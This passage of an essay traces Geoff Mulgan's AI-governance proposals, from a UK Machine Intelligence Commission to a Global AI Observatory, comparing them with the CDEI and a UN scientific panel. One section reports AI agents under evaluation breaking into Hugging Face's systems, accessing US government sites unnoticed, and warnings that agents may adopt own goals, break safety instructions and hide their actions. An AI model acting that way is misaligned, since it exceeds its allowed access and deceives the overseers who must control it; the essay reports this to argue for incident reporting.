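Nesta was delighted, and said in July 2018 that the government was "now" implementing its proposed commission in the form of the Centre. The government gave Nesta less credit. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) thanks Nesta and lists Mulgan's paper among 14 reports and initiatives that had provided "an important foundation". But it names the Royal Society and British Academy, the Commons science committee and the Royal Statistical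 Society as the bodies that had called for such an institution, and omits Nesta.

The larger difference was in powers. Mulgan wanted an institution that could investigate and act, whereas the Centre was to look for gaps in the rules, promote good practice and advise ministers, who promised to respond once a year. The department said the Centre would not regulate, because Britain already had regulators for each sector. Nor could the Centre make a company show its records. The consultation said it might one day need a legal power to request information from businesses, and promised to put it on a statutory footing "as soon as possible". Nesta's claim was therefore true of the Centre's subject but not of its powers. Mulgan's whole argument depended on an institution earning trust through inspections, which the Centre could not carry out.

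In *Algorithms, regulation and governance readiness*, Andrews discusses Mulgan's proposed commission alongside the Oxford Internet Institute's call for an AI watchdog. Both proposals lost to the view, shared by committees in the Commons and the Lords, that existing regulators should handle AI in their own fields. There was a decent case for that view, since the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, had years of experience with trading algorithms and a new commission would have started with none. But as Andrews points out, only a limited range of regulators gave evidence to the Commons inquiry on algorithms, and nobody had checked whether the rest could cope.

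The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation never got a statutory footing. In September 2021 ministers announced that they had no plans to give it one and that it would no longer have to report to Parliament separately from its department (UK Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2021). Its main job was now to put the government's data and AI policy into practice. The advisory board ended in 2023, after working under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. One former member, quoted by Computer Weekly, said that members had assumed at the start that the Centre would become independent, and that ministers later "weren't invested in what we were doing".

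In February 2024 the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* that the new name reflected the unit's mission more accurately. Eleven months later the department split the unit between three of its other teams, according to the unit's farewell post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025).

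It did not close the gap Mulgan had identified. In January 2026 a peer asked the government for a Warnock-style commission on superintelligence. The peer worried that the AI Security Institute, a government body, was working out what AI does "rather than what it should do" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026).

### Anticipatory regulation

The commission was one part of a broader idea that Nesta called anticipatory regulation. It offers regulators a procedure for fields where nobody yet knows what works, which Mulgan had described in his 2003 essay. In *Anticipatory regulation*, Mulgan (2017) contrasted it with the prevailing view of recent decades that rules should be constant, simple and predictable. This approach works badly when an industry changes faster than its rules.

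The regulator starts while a product is still in development and defines the result it wants instead of prescribing how to reach it. It then gives temporary, conditional permission for a trial, monitors the data, and revises both the permission and its own rules based on what it finds. Nesta described this as "test-and-evolve rather than solve-and-leave".

The Financial Conduct Authority's "sandbox", which opened in 2016, shows how this works. A firm applies to test a new kind of financial product on real customers. If the authority accepts, it can give the firm a restricted authorisation that covers only the agreed test, with a limited number of customers and safeguards such as compensation if something goes wrong. The firm and the regulator watch the results together, and the firm reports on them at the end. If it wants to sell the product widely, it has to get the restrictions lifted.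 The authority also learns where its rules are out of date, and the test puts only a few customers at risk instead of a whole market.

Mulgan presented anticipatory regulation as already emerging, and he did not invent the sandbox. Nesta gave the approach a name and a set of principles, and worked on projects in banking, energy, law and drones. Nesta's *A working model for anticipatory regulation* urged the government to encourage regulators to experiment, and suggested an innovation fund to help them. Ministers set up a fund for regulators in 2018, which according to Nesta supported work on subjects from AI in law to automated boats. They also created the Regulatory Horizons Council, a committee of experts that advises on the rules new technologies will need. OECD OPSI's *Turning Anticipatory Regulation from Principle to Practice* treats the council as an example of the approach.

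This idea did rather better in Whitehall than the commission had, because it helped companies get products to market and gave nobody the power to inspect them against their will. Firms choose whether to apply to a sandbox, so those with something to hide can stay out. The approach also brings regulators very close to the companies they oversee. According to a post for LSE that favours it, regulators should know, "confidentially", what firms are working on. Such private knowledge may well lead to better rules, but it cannot do much for public trust, which was Mulgan's reason for wanting an institution.

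He continued to worry about trust. For the opening of FutureFest in July 2018, Nesta commissioned a YouGov survey in which 41 per cent of British adults said AI was at least as great a threat to mankind as nuclear weapons, and 52 per cent supported international regulation or limits like those on nuclear technology. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons in the question probably pushed the numbers up. Nesta used the occasion to call on Britain to lead a global debate about codes of conduct and "new institutions" to guide the AI industry. It did not say what form those institutions should take, and Mulgan left Nesta in 2019 before he had worked out an answer.

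## UCL, new public institutions and global AI governance, 2020–2026

At University College London (UCL), Mulgan joined the engineering faculty instead of a politics department. His department, Science, Technology, Engineering and Public Policy (STEaPP), suited him because he had worried since his time at MIT that politicians and technologists did not understand each other. He helped create an undergraduate degree there, Science and Engineering for Social Change, and was a founding editor of *Collective Intelligence*, an academic journal on the subject of his book *Big Mind*.

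In 2020 he received a knighthood for services to the creative economy, presumably for his work at Nesta. Cardiff University gave him an honorary fellowship in 2022.

### Two books on imagination and power

*Another World Is Possible* (2022) is about political imagination. Mulgan argued that people can easily picture climate disaster or clever new machines, but struggle to picture a better welfare state or democracy a generation from now. According to the blog *Collective Intelligence* (2023), which is unrelated to the journal, his message is that people have become too pessimistic, and need to imagine different futures and act together to bring some of them about. Mulgan suggested ways to start, such as extending an existing idea, reversing it or applying it to another field.

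His own career only partly supports this diagnosis. After 2016 Britain had his design for an AI watchdog, but ministers chose something weaker.

*When Science Meets Power* (2024) is about what Mulgan calls the "science-politics paradox". He told the Carnegie Council that science can do enormous good and harm, so somebody has to steer it. Scientists cannot do this alone, because the choices involve more than science. In the pandemic they could tell ministers that infections might grow exponentially, but not how to weigh the young against the old or health against the economy. That leaves politicians and governments, who can pass laws, ban some research and fund the rest, but he argued that politicians are currently badly equipped for the job.

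Mulgan thought politicians and scientists had both come out of Britain's COVID-19 inquiry pretty badly. In his view, politicians had hidden behind the slogan of following the science, while scientists who were in theory only advisers had almost been making the decisions, without training or clear accountability. He thought many of the scientists also knew a lot about biomedicine but very little about mental health.

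One of his remedies is to train politicians. He said politics is about the only serious profession people can enter without training, whereas Chinese ministers and governors attend residential courses every year. He wanted every country to have an academy for politicians, and called his own Oxford degree in philosophy, politics and economics "completely inadequate" for the issues leaders now deal with.

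The book departs from Mulgan's 1999 note on Horizon, in which he thought it wrong to make ministers and generalist officials decide on extremely complex technology. By 2024 he had concluded that only they could legitimately do so. But Horizon suggests that training is not enough, since Blair asked the right question without any technical education and lacked only a reliable answer.

### The Global AI Observatory

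Mulgan had already proposed a way to supply such answers on AI. In July 2023, *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* argued that governments cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand, and that companies deliberately keep much of the most important work secret (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023). Mulgan's co-authors were Thomas Malone of MIT, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project, Joshua Tan of the Metagovernance Project and Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

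They gave GAIO six functions:

- It would run a global database of incidents in a standard format, recording what a system was for, how its makers had trained and tested it, and what happened.
- It would keep a register of the most important AI systems, chosen by how many people they affect, for how many hours and with what stakes. Ideally it would also set rules for giving outsiders access to the models.
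- It would pool basic facts about AI, such as who spends how much, where and on what.
- Working groups would study AI's effects, good and bad, on jobs, education, media and healthcare, and make forecasts.
- It would offer governments policy options and model laws to adapt.
- It would publish an annual report, with predictions about technologies likely to come into use within two or three years.

The main model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. Like the IPCC, GAIO would have governments as members and a system for nominating experts, and scientists would establish the facts while governments decided what to do. But GAIO would have to work much faster. It would also take contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens, and might reward whistleblowers, as the US government does.

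The proposal mentions a deeper difference between climate science and AI but does not solve the problem it creates. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without oil companies' cooperation, whereas anyone assessing the newest AI models needs records that only their makers hold. The Machine Intelligence Commission proposed in 2016 would have had formal powers to investigate, but GAIO would have had to persuade companies to cooperate. The proposal relied on warning them that their attempts to control the agenda would not last long without shared knowledge.

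Mulgan expected more than one body to govern AI. In an essay for the magazine Noema, Mulgan and Siddarth set out eight kinds of harm, eight fields such as health and war, and eight kinds of response, from bans to voluntary codes. These form a cube of 512 combinations, each of which might need its own treatment. GAIO was to supply the facts for all of them.

They admitted that the idea of an IPCC for AI had been around for several years. Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey that counted 47 proposals for global AI institutions.

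### The UN panel

The United Nations created a body of this general kind, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, two years later. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August, sets out its rules. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

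Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the panel to a recommendation by an advisory body to the Secretary-General. Adam Day, who heads the Geneva office of a UN University research centre, mentioned GAIO in a 2024 book, so at least one person in the UN system knew of it. That is weak evidence that GAIO influenced the panel, especially since many similar proposals were circulating.

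| GAIO's proposed function | The UN panel |
|---|---|
| Incident database | No. Its first thematic brief examined a single incident |
| Register of important systems | No, and it has no right of access to models |
| Shared data on spending and uses | In part. It analyses existing research but has no mandate to collect data |
| Working groups on AI's effects | Largely. It can form working groups, and its first report covers the economy, health, education and human rights |
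| Policy options and model laws | No. Its reports must be "non-prescriptive" |
| Annual report and global debate | Yes. It presents its report each year at a UN meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

The UN panel does the jobs that experts can do by reading and discussing. It entirely lacks two of the evidence functions, the database and the register. Both depend on companies handing over information, which neither the panel nor Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation could demand. The panel is also not allowed to consider military AI, although Mulgan and Siddarth had listed war among their eight fields and hoped that shared incident reports would reduce the risk of an arms race.

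The lack of policy options matters less, because GAIO was meant to focus on facts and leave prescription to governments. That aim fits rather awkwardly with drafting model laws for them.

### A breach that came to light late

The case for an incident database became much stronger in 2026. In the middle of the year, OpenAI's AI agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the capital markets. OpenAI confirmed this only in late September. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the company had not noticed at the time.

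That summer, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced a brief on the breach and warned in a press release about it, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

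If GAIO's database had existed, a report on the Hugging Face breach would have recorded what the agents were for, how OpenAI had trained and tested them, and how they got out. Other organisations could then have searched their own logs for similar visits, and the SEC might have found the agents before OpenAI did. Investigators could also have compared the cases to see whether the same training or careless security had caused them. The panel can write a good study of one breach, but it does not receive the reports it would need to find a pattern across several.

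The database would still miss incidents that nobody notices, and the GAIO proposal does not make reporting compulsory. Whistleblower rewards would help where an employee knows something, as people in the computer industry did with Horizon, but not where the whole company is unaware. To be useful, the scheme would need a legal duty to report, covering both the agents' owners and the organisations that agents break into. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, pointed out that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already use incident reporting.

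In the United States, by contrast, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September. Görgen notes that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and does not provide for a public authority to receive reports.

### Too much for one organisation

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, doubted that any single body could lead the world to scientific agreement on the risks. Their paper came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment held with Oxford researchers. They argued that people want conflicting things from such a body. Including every government makes its findings legitimate but slows it down. A narrow focus on the most advanced AI keeps it coherent but loses countries that care more about sharing in the benefits. Peer-reviewed research is the most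 rigorous, but companies hold the most current information.

The IPCC shows how much the first of these conflicts can slow an assessment. Representatives of 195 governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, and the whole process usually takes five to seven years. GAIO was supposed to have comparable legitimacy and produce quick assessments, but the proposal did not explain how it could do both.

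Pouget and colleagues preferred two reports. The UN would run a broad, slow one with governments closely involved, and independent scientists would write an annual one on advanced AI, hosted by another body such as the OECD or the International Science Council.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since shown that such a body can work quickly. Its members' terms began on 12 February 2026, and it published its *Preliminary Report*, covering seven broad areas, on 1 July. But its findings do not need UN approval, so it lacks the step in the IPCC process that commits governments to the result. Its legitimacy is already in dispute. According to the Inquirer, an American representative complained of "the nontransparent way" the members had been chosen and refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. GAIO had listed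 the United States first among the countries it would have to convince.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, called the balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy fragile. Experience so far supports his view and that of Pouget and colleagues.

Their objection applies most strongly to GAIO's annual report and working groups, because those require experts and governments to agree on a judgement. It is much weaker against the database and the register, because governments can record that an agent broke into a website on a certain day without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Mulgan and his colleagues reasonably feared unconnected efforts, but they could have addressed this by standardising the records and letting several bodies interpret them.

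### "Wild claims of existential risk"

The GAIO paper also said that the media and politicians had been "easily distracted by wild claims of existential risk", meaning the risk that AI will kill everyone or permanently end human control. Mulgan and Siddarth repeated the line in Noema.

It has aged badly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was a greater than 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humankind within a decade. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that even a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe was not "remotely acceptable". Both statements appear in Bryant's *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic* (2026). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN scientific panel, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases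 preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that nobody can check. But it would be wrong to call the panel or Hubinger wild. The remark was also odd because the proposal it appeared in compared out-of-control AI to out-of-control pathogens.

Mulgan has not withdrawn it, but he has changed the argument. In *The AI distraction machine*, published in August, Mulgan (2026) described seven ways technology companies avoid regulation. One is to amplify talk of existential risk, so that media coverage of the end of humanity distracts journalists and politicians from facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright. Others are to call for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private, and to block any institution that could challenge the companies. He put the industry's federal lobbying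 budget at over $40 million for the first half of 2026.

His main example was a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, where Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and others signed an open letter about making AI safe but, he said, never acted on it. In the version on his site, *The AI distraction playbook* (2026), he added that the organisers had invited nobody with a background in designing policy.

Mulgan's claim is about what the talk does, and it is a better claim than one about whether the talk is true. The White House commitment came within weeks of it and is close to a textbook case. Executives had spent the month warning of catastrophe, then signed a document that no public authority can enforce. Some of his evidence is weaker. He wrote that the EU still had only one institution to regulate AI, a Spanish agency, which overlooks the European Commission's own AI Office.

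The argument also does not explain Bengio, a university scientist who now co-chairs a body much like the one Mulgan asked for. A danger can be real even if companies exploit it. Mulgan himself does not expect AI to stay weak. In *AI, AGI and the future*, he wrote of life with "super-intelligent machines" and imagined something like a forest, with predators, diseases and periodic fires. Human extinction is not a far-fetched idea in such a world. Mulgan would lose little by conceding the point, because the incident database, the register and access to models would help against extinction as well as against biased welfare algorithms.

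### TIAL and the mesh

In 2024 Mulgan co-founded The Institutional Architecture Lab (TIAL), which helps governments and foundations design public institutions. Its subjects include national AI regulators, global bodies to deal with climate tipping points, and ways for cities to organise care or cope with emergencies.

One of its main ideas is the "mesh". Most public bodies are pyramids, in which instructions go down and reports go up, and each ministry has its own. A mesh links levels of government with one another and with businesses and charities, so that they can share information, money and staff on a common problem. In a heatwave, for example, a national forecaster, a city council, local surgeries and a charity that visits old people each know something the others need. If a volunteer finds that a block of flats has become dangerously hot, the charity can warn the council that afternoon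 without going through a ministry.

The idea appears in his work as early as 1993, when the founders of Demos promised "a centre, not a top". A mesh also addresses Tom Bentley's 2003 complaint that the Strategy Unit put too much faith in learning at the centre, and Mulgan's observation that people high in a hierarchy filter out warnings from below.

The mesh's weak point is accountability. Horizon already involved several departments and a private company, and nobody took responsibility for finding out whether the software worked. Linking more organisations could easily make that worse. A mesh still needs someone whose job is to check, and who takes the blame if they don't.

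In *The trouble with our institutions*, an essay published by Philea on 9 September 2026, Mulgan and his TIAL co-founder Juha Leppänen sought support for this kind of work. They argued that charities and foundations had helped bring about welfare states and public broadcasters but had become "appalled bystanders" as institutions weakened. When Elon Musk's DOGE attacked American public bodies, many people were horrified but few offered alternatives. They said very little work had gone into designing institutions for AI, which left powerful companies facing weak public bodies or none.

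TIAL works with foundations, so the authors had an obvious interest in the answer. They acknowledged the fear that foundations have no legitimate role in designing public institutions, but responded mostly by asking who else would do it. They wrote that political parties are ill-suited to the work and that businesses will put their own interests first. A fuller reply would be that foundations can pay for designs while elected governments decide whether to adopt them, as happened with Nesta and the Machine Intelligence Commission.

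### Knowledge twins

GAIO was meant to give governments facts about AI. In *Knowledge Twins*, published a few days before the Philea essay, Mulgan (2026) proposed something similar for everything else that governments do. Every policy rests on a belief about cause and effect, such as that spending money in a certain way will produce a certain result. He wants each ministry or agency to publish the beliefs behind its policies in a "knowledge twin" and keep it up to date.

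Officials would begin with the questions that matter to the people who will use the answers. Mulgan's example is a 2015 Dutch exercise in which the public sent in 11,700 questions for scientists and the organisers grouped them into 140. Officials would then gather data, build models of what causes what, and add research findings and the practical knowledge of people who do the work. The government's own language models would help combine all this into something people can read. Officials would revise the twin as results came in.

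In a knowledge twin, for example, a nursery manager could have challenged the assumption in the Strategy Unit's 2002 childcare review about how many children each new place would serve, and officials could have corrected it once places opened. Mulgan points out that economic policy already works a little like this, because governments publish forecasts and independent institutes scrutinise them.

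Ministers may be less keen, because a public list of assumptions also gives the opposition something to attack. Departments will be tempted to publish the safe assumptions and keep the doubtful ones in private memos. Mulgan should know this, since he put his own doubts about Horizon in a confidential memo. Outsiders would need the right to test knowledge twins, because an AI system that summarises a department's evidence will not help much if the department has left out the awkward parts.

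Mulgan's latest appeal, to universities, came in *Analysis is not enough. Social sciences should propose solutions*, published on 2 December. Mulgan (2026) argued that social scientists have become very good at analysing problems but have largely stopped proposing what to do about them. He noted that Andy Burnham's government had promised a ten-year plan, a National Care Service and British "sovereignty" over AI, but he found "literally no" academic designs for a care service. By contrast, academics had been drawing up plans for a national health service decades before Britain got one. Benjamin Moore, a professor at Liverpool and Oxford, did so in the 1910s.

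He may well be right about care, but he overstates the case on AI when he writes that universities had produced hardly any proposals for regulation until very recently. The Oxford Internet Institute was calling for an AI watchdog around the time he proposed his commission, and the survey Natorski cites had found its 47 proposals by 2023, the year Mulgan and his colleagues added theirs.
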